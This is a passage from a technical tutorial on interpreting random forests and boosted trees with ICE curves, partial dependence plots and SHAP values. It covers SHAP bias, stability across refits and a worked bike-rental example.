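Averaging also blurs real jumps. Suppose a feature takes whole-number values, with one training row at each, and the outcome jumps by 10 between 20 and 21 and is otherwise constant. A tree trained on both of those rows splits at 20.5. But each row is missing from about 37% of a forest's trees, and a tree trained without the row at 21 splits at 21, halfway between 20 and 22. The forest's average therefore has a step of about 4.6 at 20.5, steps of about 1.7 at 20 and 21, and smaller ones further out. If boosted trees are each trained on all the rows, they all split at 20.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 trees reproduce 99.5% of the jump at that point.

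Random forests approximate smooth relationships better than boosted trees do. A forest splits at many slightly different thresholds, so its predictions change in small steps, while a boosted model with few trees can have large steps that correspond to nothing in the data.

Both kinds of ensemble give flat predictions beyond a feature's outermost split threshold. If the largest house in the training data has 400 square metres, every ICE curve for floor area is level from there on. This isn't evidence that extra space stops adding value.

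Forests also tend to predict too low when the outcome is high and too high when it is low. Suppose the outcome equals x, the training rows have x = 1, 2, …, 100, and each tree may split only once. The best split is in the middle, so a tree predicts 25.5 below it and 75.5 above it. A forest of such trees predicts about 75 for x = 100 however many trees it has, because they all make the same error. Boosting fits each new tree to the remaining errors, so its prediction approaches 100 as trees are added. Stopping early leaves some of the error. With a learning rate of 0.05 and 50 trees, a boosted model still falls about 8% short of the full height of even a single jump in the outcome.

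Real forests have deep trees, so the error is much smaller than in this example, but it grows when other features take most of the splits. *Feature Importance* (2023) simulates an outcome that rises by 5 for each unit of W and falls by 2 for each unit of any of 20 other features, all correlated with W. The forest's fitted curve for W departed further from the true slope of 5 as the correlation increased, and a measure of W's importance derived from the forest was biased towards zero. Three R packages had the same problem. W's effect is hard to isolate because the other features usually rise with it. At a correlation of 0.5, they lower the outcome by more than W raises it, so the average outcome falls by 15 for each unit increase in W.

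### Inflated SHAP values on training rows

Fully grown trees fit noise, so SHAP values credit features unrelated to the outcome. Any given training row is in the sample of about 63% of a forest's trees. If every leaf holds a single row, each of these trees predicts that row's outcome exactly. Suppose the average outcome is 100, no feature carries any information, and one row has an outcome of 130. The remaining trees predict about 100 for it, so the forest predicts 0.63 · 130 + 0.37 · 100, or about 119. The row's SHAP values then add up to about +19, all of it assigned to useless features. On an ICE plot, this row's curve has a bump at its dot and drops as the feature moves away from that value. New rows rarely land on such a bump.

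SHAP values are inflated most for features with many distinct values, because these offer the algorithm more places to split. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of them affected the outcome, yet the continuous feature and those with many categories had much larger SHAP values. In a forest that predicted survival on the Titanic, the passenger's ID number accounted for a sizeable share of the SHAP importance.

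Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, proposed a correction based on the trees' samples. A row is "in-bag" for the trees that trained on it and "out-of-bag" for the rest. The procedure is:

1. For every row, compute one set of SHAP values from its in-bag trees and another from its out-of-bag trees.
2. For each feature j, fit a straight line that predicts the out-of-bag values from the in-bag values. Call its slope β_j.
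3. Multiply the feature's SHAP values by β_j.
4. Multiply all of a row's values by one common factor so that they again add up to the prediction minus the average.

In-bag and out-of-bag SHAP values agree for a useful feature, so β_j stays well above zero, but they are nearly unrelated for a noise feature, where β_j is close to zero. In a simulation with one informative feature out of five, the in-bag values explained 91% of the variance of the out-of-bag values for that feature and at most 5% for the others. In the Titanic forest, the ID number was the second most important contributor to one passenger's prediction according to ordinary SHAP values, but its contribution was tiny after the correction.

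The last step can make SHAP values larger instead of smaller. Suppose a row has SHAP values of 4 and −3 and the slopes are 0.5 and 0.6. The shrunken values are 2 and −1.8, which add up to 0.2 instead of 1, so both are multiplied by 5. The final values are 10 and −9, more than double the original sizes. The correction is therefore safer for ranking features over the whole dataset, which was Loecher's main aim, than for explaining single rows.

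A larger simulation had 2,000 rows and 50 features, five of them informative. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature, so 0.5 is chance. Ordinary SHAP values scored 0.66, out-of-bag values 0.73 and corrected values 0.89. But *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found that out-of-bag values did best with 0.85, followed by ordinary values with 0.82 and corrected values with 0.79. It averaged over only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, so the small differences may be chance.

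Leaf size might explain why ordinary SHAP values did so much better in the later test. Loecher's trees had single-row leaves, while the forests in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments had at least five rows per leaf. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that deep trees favour noise features more than shallow trees do, but their proof is for an older importance measure based on how much each split improves the fit. Larger leaves are the simplest remedy to try, and they may not reduce accuracy.

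Computing SHAP values for held-out rows also helps, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the model uses the passenger's ID and its predictions vary with the ID for new passengers too. Loecher points out that the inflated values correctly describe what the forest does and are biased only as a measure of what matters in the world. A simple check for that second use is to add a column of random numbers before training. If a real feature's average absolute SHAP value is no larger than the random column's, it is not evidence that the feature matters.

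Saabas's path-based values are inflated in the same way, but in other respects they are surprisingly close to SHAP values. Loecher and Wu (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, computed both kinds of values for forests and XGBoost models on 164 classification datasets and found them very strongly correlated for most features. They also retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and found that the subset's total importance tracked the model's loss almost equally well with either method.

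The four-cell tree suggests a reason. For a row with both features above 0, the tree with x1 at the root gives path-based values of 4 for x1 and 2 for x2, and the tree with x2 at the root gives 2 and 4. A forest with equal numbers of both trees gives 3 and 3, equal to the interventional SHAP values. SHAP averages over all orders of the features, and a forest averages over many of them because its trees split on the features in different orders. The path-based values take much less computation, so they can serve for a quick ranking, but they can correlate with SHAP values and still differ in size. For regression, Loecher and Wu report only that first explorations suggested similar results.

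### Stability across seeds and samples

When features are correlated, retraining a boosted model can change which of them gets the credit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) traces this to the fact that boosting fits trees in sequence. If two features carry almost the same information, a tiny difference decides which one the first tree uses. That tree removes only part of the signal, and the same feature fits the remainder slightly better, so later trees tend to use it again. In a random forest, the trees are built independently and each split considers only a random subset of features, so either feature can be used when the other is not in the subset.

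To test this, they computed feature importance (the average absolute SHAP value) in 50 repetitions and measured stability as the average rank correlation between repetitions. A value of 1 means the ranking never changed.

| Data | One boosted model | One very large boosted model | Average of 30 boosted models | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | – |
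| superconductors, 81 features | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | – |
| California house prices, 8 features | 0.969 | – | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| breast cancer, 30 features | 0.376 | – | 0.862 | 0.922 |

Adding trees to a single boosted model made its ranking less stable, while averaging the SHAP values of independently trained models made the ranking more stable. Each single model was the best of 30 random settings in its repetition, so some of the instability comes from changes in settings. The forest was the most stable model for house prices, but its typical error was 13% higher than that of the single boosted model, so the more stable explanation may not be worth the loss of accuracy.

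No method can remove this instability from a single model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to the model, remain stable under retraining and also order every pair of features. For two interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They derive that, in boosted trees, the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation, or about 5 times when ρ is 0.9. The formula assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits, and it needed a correction factor to fit measured ratios. In a forest, the imbalance shrinks as trees are added.

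Averaging importance over refits helps rank features whose average importance differs. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average importance and σ the standard deviation of that difference across refits. Averaging 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models leaves about a 5% chance of ranking the two in the wrong order. If σ is twice Δ, that takes 11 models. The averaged SHAP values exactly explain the average of those models but not any single one, so an analyst who reports them should ideally also use the averaged model for prediction.

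Changing the seed tests only part of the instability. In a simulation that varied both the data sample and the model, Caraker and colleagues attributed 41% of the variance in a single boosted model's importance values to the choice of model and 38% to the data sample. Refitting on bootstrap samples (rows drawn at random with replacement) also tests the effect of the data sample. Changing the seed may have no effect in XGBoost, which by default uses every row and feature for every tree. The analyst has to switch on row or feature sampling first.

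To see how far a plot can be trusted, an analyst can overlay the refits:

1. Set aside a group of held-out rows to explain, and fix the background data and the grid.
2. Refit the model on 10 or more bootstrap samples, with a new seed each time.
3. Draw the centred PDP from every refit on one pair of axes.
4. Choose a few rows, and draw each row's ICE curves from all the refits in a panel of their own.
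5. For the same rows, plot the range of each feature's SHAP value over the refits.

The separate panels matter because two kinds of spread look alike. ICE curves that differ in shape across rows in a single model indicate an interaction, while differences across refits for the same row indicate that the data don't determine the curve's shape.

*RoSHAP* (2026) argues that about 10 bootstrap refits can be enough, since nearly every row then appears in at least one sample and the computation takes a hundredth of the time of 1,000 refits. But 10 refits give only a rough estimate of the spread, because the standard deviation is uncertain by about 24%, compared with 7% for 100 refits. Ten refits will still reveal a shape that appears in some refits but not others, which is often all the analyst needs to know.

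Zhu and colleagues propose a method for classification models that avoids refitting. They add a few imaginary rows with unknown outcomes to the leaves and calculate the interval within which each SHAP value could move. For forests on four datasets, the widths of these intervals had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 with the ranges from 100 bootstrap refits. For single trees, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57.

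### Agreement between the two model types

Forests and boosted trees agree with each other less than boosted models agree among themselves. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (another boosting program), a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 classification datasets. The comparison used only test rows for which all five models predicted the same class. For each row and each pair of models, it measured the rank correlation between the two sets of SHAP values:

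| Pair | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| two boosting programs | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| a boosting program and the forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| a tree ensemble and the logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

In 77% of pairs, the models' three most important features differed. Thackshanaramana suggests that forests spread importance across more features because they average many dissimilar trees, while boosting concentrates it on fewer.

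These figures probably overstate the disagreement in regression. Two models can predict the same class with quite different probabilities, so their outputs were not really equal. TreeSHAP also normally explains log-odds for boosted classifiers and probabilities for forests, and the change of scale can reorder the features. Regressions fitted to squared error avoid this problem. The paper also concludes that random variation in training does not contribute to the disagreement, because XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. But XGBoost's defaults involve no random sampling, so changing the seed was unlikely to affect the result.

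Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, better measure the variation from retraining. They trained six models to predict whether a shipment would go by air or by land and sea, and compared each model's top five features by mean absolute SHAP value across 20 random splits of the data. The overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) averaged 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for the forest. Two lists that share four of their five features have an overlap of 0.67. The overlap between different models averaged only 0.44, or about three shared features, though this average includes linear models and neural networks. The forest and the boosted trees were almost equally accurate (86.8% and 86.7%), and both relied mainly on quantity, price, weight and value.

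The models use different features, so the disagreement does not mean that the SHAP values are wrong. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced each model's top five features with their averages, the predicted probabilities changed by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 when they replaced five random features.

For single rows, Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations over all pairs of available models. A fifth model agreed with the other four in 89% of cases when their average was above 0.7, and in 34% when it was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same data used to test them, so they are a rough guide at best.

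Before trusting a shape, an analyst should fit both a forest and a boosted model and plot their centred PDPs together with the ICE curves of a few rows. A bend that appears in only one model needs another explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence where both algorithms have the same limitation, such as at the flat ends of the curves or in regions without data. A non-tree model is a better comparison there.

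### Monotonicity and interaction constraints

If a larger house should never be cheaper than an otherwise identical smaller one, the analyst can build this into the model with a monotonicity constraint, which makes the algorithm reject splits that would break the rule. XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn's boosted trees offer it, as do scikit-learn's random forests in recent versions. Every ICE curve for floor area then rises or stays level, and a row's interventional SHAP value for floor area can't fall if its floor area alone increases. The points in the SHAP dependence plot can still go down from left to right in places, because the houses differ in other ways.

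The constraint can also test whether a dip in the unconstrained curve is real. If the constrained model predicts held-out rows just as well as the unconstrained one, the dip was probably noise. If its error is clearly higher, the dip may be real, and the constraint would hide it. The model can also move the dip to the curve of a correlated feature, for example from floor area to the number of rooms, so the analyst should check that plot too.

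Interaction constraints specify which features may appear together on a path through a tree. XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn's `HistGradientBoostingRegressor` have them, but scikit-learn's random forests don't. An analyst can apply them to single features, as Mayer did, whereas a depth limit affects every feature. To find out how much complexity the data support, an analyst can fit boosted models of depth 1, 2, 3 and 6, tune each one and compare their errors on the same held-out rows. If depth 2 predicts as well as depth 6, the analyst can use the depth-2 model and get simpler plots.

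### Telling a real step from a fitted one

Every curve from a tree ensemble has steps, so a step alone is not evidence of a jump in the data. A slope usually appears as a series of steps of similar size, while a real jump is larger than the steps around it. A real jump should also have a plausible cause at its position, such as a tax threshold or a change in the recording method. A step in the middle of a wide gap between observed values shows only that the change happens somewhere in that gap.

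The next check is to refit the model on bootstrap samples. A real jump stays within a few neighbouring feature values and keeps roughly the same height across refits, while steps created by the fitting move around or disappear. In a forest, the analyst should look for a short, steep ramp instead of a vertical line.

Held-out outcomes provide the most direct evidence. Suppose the training data suggest a jump of 10 between 20 and 21. For every held-out row near the jump, the analyst computes

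r_i = outcome of row i − ICE_i(20)

This subtracts what the model predicts for the row with the feature set to 20, which removes most of the other features' influence. If the jump is real, r averages about 0 just below it and about 10 just above it. With 200 rows on each side and a standard deviation of 20, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2. A steady slope would also produce a difference, so it is better to fit a straight line on each side and compare the lines' values at the jump. This doubles the standard error to about 4, so a jump of 10 would still be noticeable but one of 3 would not.

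The position of the jump must come from the training rows alone, because an analyst who searches the held-out rows for the largest difference will find a jump even in pure noise.

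## A worked analysis of hourly bike rentals

Several groups have explained models of the same public dataset, hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Together, their results cover the whole procedure, from the first ICE plot to the final report. Because the groups used different models and versions of the data, an analyst can compare the patterns but shouldn't combine the numbers.

### The data and the models

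The data cover the Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012. Each row gives the number of bikes rented in one hour, along with the hour, weekday, month, season, year and weather (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Bike Sharing*, 2013). Two more features mark holidays and working days (all days except weekends and holidays). Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) report in *Effector* that the data have 17,379 rows, with between 1 and 977 rentals each. The two years had 17,544 hours, so 165 are missing. Since no row has zero rentals, some of the missing hours may be ones when nobody rented a bike.

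The original file rescales temperature to run from 0 to 1. The copy in *Bike_Sharing_Demand* (Fanaee-T and Gama, 2020) gives temperature and wind speed in natural units. It also marks the counts of casual and registered riders, which add up to the outcome, as columns to ignore.

Most of the results below come from four analyses. Two are of random forests (Herbinger et al.; Laberge et al.), one is of boosted trees (the scikit-learn documentation), and one is of a neural network (Gkolemis et al.), included only for comparison.

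| Analysis | Model | Inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbinger and colleagues | random forest | 10 features, including casual riders but not the year | – |
| Laberge and colleagues | random forest | 10 features, including the year but not casual riders | – |
| scikit-learn | 50 boosted trees | 11 features, without the year or casual riders | R² of 0.62 |
| Gkolemis and colleagues | neural network | 11 features, including the year but not casual riders | typical error of about 54 rentals |

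The standard deviation of the rentals is 181, so the network explains about 91% of their variance. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) reports almost the same error, 55.4, for an explainable boosting machine, a boosted-tree model limited to main effects and pairwise interactions. The two tests probably used different rows, but the similar errors suggest that pairwise interactions are enough to predict most of the variation.

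The boosted trees from scikit-learn look much worse, but their test was harder. They were trained on every fifth hour of 2011 and tested on hours in 2012, when people rented more bikes, and the year was not an input. A random split is easier because neighbouring hours of the same day end up in both the training and the test data.

### Two daily patterns

The hour of the day is the most important feature in both Laberge and colleagues' forest and the neural network. Herbinger and colleagues found that the ICE curves for this feature have two shapes. On working days, predicted rentals peak in the morning and evening rush hours and drop in between. On other days, they rise to a single peak in the afternoon.

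The PDP averages the two shapes. About two thirds of the days are working days, so the average keeps the commuting peaks but lowers them. In scikit-learn's boosted model, the PDP for the hour feature peaks at around 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. An operator who relied on this curve would put out extra bikes early on Sunday mornings, when few people want them.

With ICE curves alone, an analyst would see two patterns but not what separates them. Colouring the curves by working day explains the split here, but only because the analyst thought to try that feature.

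An analyst with only a SHAP dependence plot would see the 8 a.m. points spread out vertically and suspect an interaction. Colouring the points would again reveal the two kinds of day, but the gap between them would be about half its true size, because SHAP assigns the other half to the working-day feature. Single points are also less reliable than the overall shape. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) separated the main effects from the interactions in an XGBoost model of these data. The main effects it found for hour and temperature were close to those from TreeSHAP, but the TreeSHAP values were noisy enough to mislead someone reading them one row at a time.

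In that XGBoost model, hour interacts most strongly with day of the week, and the paper doesn't list working day as a feature. The pattern is the same, with a midday peak at weekends and two peaks on working days. When a model contains both features, one of them can account for most of the interaction. In Laberge and colleagues' forest, hour interacts strongly with working day and hardly at all with weekday. A single split on working day separates the two patterns, while separating Saturday and Sunday from the other days takes two splits on weekday.

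The number of casual riders, a feature in Herbinger and colleagues' forest, causes a different problem. An ICE curve for hour keeps this number fixed. For a row from 3 a.m., when there are hardly any casual riders, the curve predicts 2 p.m. rentals as if there were still hardly any. If many weekend riders are casual, these curves understate the afternoon peak. The forest also couldn't forecast demand, because nobody knows the number of casual riders in advance.

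### One feature with three different ranks

Laberge and colleagues ranked the features of their forest in three ways, using the whole dataset as background. The working-day feature ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance according to the PDP.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model covers only two hours of the day, which are equally common, and that two thirds of the days are working days. It predicts these rentals:

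| | Working day | Other day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 450 | 150 |
| 2 p.m. | 150 | 450 |

The average over the two hours is 300 for both kinds of day, so the PDP for working day is flat. The prediction for 8 a.m. on a working day is 450, while the average over both kinds of day at that hour is 350. Laberge and colleagues' version of permutation importance uses the whole difference of 100, which is also the height of the mean-centred ICE curve. The SHAP value for working day is only 50 because SHAP splits the interaction equally between working day and hour.

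In the forest, temperature and year rank just below working day by permutation importance. Both probably have sizeable main effects, which SHAP counts in full, so they can outrank working day by SHAP because it acts almost entirely through an interaction. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) also found, in a separate analysis of the hourly data, that working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with hour.

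An analyst with only the PDP might drop the working-day feature as useless, while one with only SHAP would keep it but underestimate it. In the small example, the analyst could read a SHAP value of 50 as meaning that about 50 of the 450 rentals depend on its being a working day, but the prediction falls by 300 if the day is changed to a non-working one. ICE curves for working day would show this drop at 8 a.m. and an equal rise at 2 p.m., but not how to divide the 150 rentals above the average between the hour and the kind of day. SHAP gives 100 to the hour and 50 to the working day.

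Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for cases where two methods disagree. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and features, then compares their reference data and treatment of unknown features, and then measures the approximation error in each. The analyst should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches. The three rankings of the forest share a model, output and background dataset, but differ because they count interactions differently. For PDPs, SHAP values and ICE curves, the protocol therefore also needs a check of how much of each interaction each method includes.

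The working-day feature also has an extrapolation problem. The weekday and holiday columns determine its value, so changing it alone creates impossible rows, such as a Sunday that is a working day. To ask what would happen on another kind of day, an analyst should change all three columns together, for example from an ordinary Tuesday to a Sunday. For the same reason, adding up the three features' SHAP values is safer than interpreting them separately.

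### Splitting the hours into regions

The explanations disagree because of interactions, so the next step is to look for groups of rows where the interactions are weaker. Laberge and colleagues first measured the interactions between pairs of features, both in the forest and in a boosted model of the same data. In both models, hour interacted most strongly with working day, followed by temperature, year, and humidity. The average squared value for hour and working day was about 3.5 times that for hour and temperature, so the typical interaction was nearly twice as large.

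The interaction between hour and year may depend on the output scale. If rentals grew by the same percentage at every hour, the interaction would disappear in a model of log rentals.

Laberge and colleagues then grew FD-Trees, which split the rows so as to weaken the interactions. Every tree split first on working day. This split also hardly changed when they repeated the search ten times on different random samples of rows, but the later splits varied from tree to tree. One tree of depth 2 divided the forest's rows into four regions:

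| Day | Early region | Later region |
|---|---|---|
| working day | up to hour 6 | after hour 6 |
| other day | up to hour 9 | after hour 9 |

Within these regions, the PDP and the SHAP values are closer, and the plots show effects that the global plots blur. Temperature has very little effect on predicted rentals in the early hours but a considerable effect later in the day, especially on days off. The results for humidity are similar. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* supports the temperature result, since it found that hour and temperature interact more strongly on days off. A plausible reason is that people ride for pleasure in the daytime and in good weather, while commuters have less choice.

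An analyst with only a global SHAP plot for temperature would see the points trend upward and might conclude that warm weather raises demand at all hours. Even at 4 a.m., when the forest's prediction barely responds to temperature, a warm row can get a positive SHAP value for temperature, because SHAP also averages over cases where the hour is unknown. ICE curves would show the nearly flat responses directly, but an analyst with only these curves would still need to find out that the flat ones belong to the early hours, most obviously by colouring the curves by hour.

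In regional plots, the SHAP values for hour jump at the border between two regions even where the forest's predictions don't. A SHAP value of zero means average for that region, so a zero at 4 a.m. and a zero at 5 p.m. represent very different numbers of bikes. Temperature and month also remain correlated within the regions, so interventional and conditional SHAP values can still differ. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to regions that also bring these two versions closer together.

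The result for temperature is less clear in Herbinger and colleagues' forest. Their test for interactions, PINT, flagged only hour and working day, and the p-values of all other features were close to 1. Herbinger and colleagues used ALE curves instead of PDPs because season and the two temperature features are correlated. A single GADGET split on working day removed 88% of the variation between rows in the effects of hour and working day.

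When they allowed splits on temperature too, GADGET also divided the working days by temperature. This reduced the remaining differences for hour by a further 15%, but the differences for temperature itself by only 3%. Herbinger and colleagues conclude that interactions can be asymmetric. Another possible explanation is that this forest has the number of casual riders as an input and can use it instead of temperature, since casual riders may be the people most sensitive to the weather.

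For the neural network, Gkolemis and colleagues also found that the effect of hour split first by working day, then by temperature for days off and by year for working days. One curve per feature accounted for 70.3% of the variance of the network's predictions, and replacing the single curve for hour with regional curves added 18.7 percentage points. Splitting the curve for working day as well added nothing, because the regional curves for hour already contained the same interaction. Regional plots for both features would therefore repeat that interaction.

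The split by working day appears in two forests, a boosted model, and a neural network, which is good evidence that it reflects the data. The splits on temperature differ between the models, so an analyst should present each as a property of one model until refits confirm it.

### Temperature and humidity in a boosted model

The scikit-learn example draws 50 ICE curves each for temperature and humidity, using training rows and a grid of 20 values. The PDPs show predicted rentals rising with temperature and falling with humidity and wind speed. The centred ICE curves also show that predictions for some rows hardly change with temperature, while predictions for others fall above 35 °C. Some of the humidity curves drop sharply above 80%.

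The curves have no dots at the observed values, so a reader can't tell which rows come from hot days. A January row at 35 °C is an extrapolation. The model also has separate features for the actual and the "feeling" temperature, and an ICE curve changes only one of them, so it can combine an air temperature of 35 °C with a feeling temperature near freezing. Raising both together would better show what the model predicts for a hot day.

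To test whether the interactions matter, the scikit-learn example retrained the model with all of them forbidden, and the R² for 2012 fell from 0.62 to 0.38. Such a large drop on a different year is strong evidence that at least some of the interactions are real, though part of it may be because the restricted model kept the same settings instead of being tuned separately. The restricted model is additive and so easier to explain, but its PDPs are less trustworthy here. They have local spikes, especially for humidity, which the example suggests could come from overfitting as the model compensates for the missing interactions.

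A two-feature PDP shows the average prediction for each combination of temperature and humidity. In scikit-learn's plot, the pattern changes at about 20 °C:

- Above 20 °C, rentals depend on humidity in much the same way at every temperature.
- Below 20 °C, rentals change continuously with both features.
- Around 20 °C, rentals rise steeply with temperature in dry air but more gently when humidity is above 70%.

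An analyst with only the ICE curves for temperature would know that temperature interacts with something, but not that humidity is involved. With only SHAP dependence plots, the analyst could identify humidity by colouring the points, but each plot would show only half of the interaction between temperature and humidity. The sharp drops above 80% humidity would look milder, and the flat temperature curves would look like gentle slopes.

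The two-feature plot is also limited because it averages over all hours and both kinds of day. Laberge and colleagues found that temperature interacted far more strongly with hour than with humidity in their forest, with a squared interaction measure about ten times as large. Their data and settings were different, but if the same is true of scikit-learn's model, most of the variation between the temperature curves comes from the hour. In that case, the analyst should start with the two-feature plot for temperature and hour, with separate panels for working days and days off.

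### What the report should state

Another person can judge these results only if the report says how the analyst produced them. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions such as SHAP values, as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. For a model of bike rentals, the items would look like this:

| Checklist item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | algorithm, settings, training period and test error, and whether the values are in rentals or their logarithm |
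| 2. Features | whether casual riders are an input, and whether weekday, holiday and working day count as one feature or three |
| 3. Reference data | which hours form the background data, and how many |
| 4. Treatment of unknown features | interventional, path-dependent or conditional SHAP |
| 5. Method of computation | exact TreeSHAP or sampling of feature subsets |
| 6. Mathematical properties | for example, that the values add up to the prediction minus the average |
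| 7. Approximation and randomness | random seeds and the error from a limited background sample |
| 8. Sanity check | how the values change when the model is random or learns from shuffled outcomes |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | a measure of how well the values match the model's behaviour, and how much they vary |
| 10. Known weaknesses | for example, that the two temperature features are correlated |

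Items 3 and 4 matter most for SHAP. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP by default for tabular data, and a discussion of conditional values where features are structurally connected, as weekday and working day are. Item 7 is easy to overlook when the algorithm is exact. If a model's predictions vary about as much as the rentals do, their average has a standard error of roughly 18 bikes with 100 random background hours, and between 5 and 6 with 1,000.

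Item 6 adds little once the report names the SHAP version. For item 8, retraining on shuffled rental counts suits tree ensembles better than randomising the model's weights, a test designed for neural networks.

Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for attributions, so a report with ICE curves needs some further details:

- the rows behind the curves, how the analyst chose them, and whether they come from the training data
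- the grid values and the range they cover
- the point or average used for centring
- any features that changed together with the plotted one
- where each curve leaves the range of similar observed rows

The answers to most of these questions are in the code for scikit-learn's example, which draws 50 random training rows with a fixed seed, uses 20 grid values and centres the curves at the lowest one. Held-out rows would be better for a report on which features matter for rentals in Washington, rather than for the fitted model's predictions, because noise can inflate SHAP values for training rows.

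Stability checks should refit the model on bootstrap samples of whole days or weeks. Sampling single hours would make the results look too stable, because the hours of one day share the same weather and much of the same demand. The analyst should report the number of refits, whether the two daily patterns appeared in all of them, how far features such as temperature moved in the ranking, and whether a forest and a boosted model agree.
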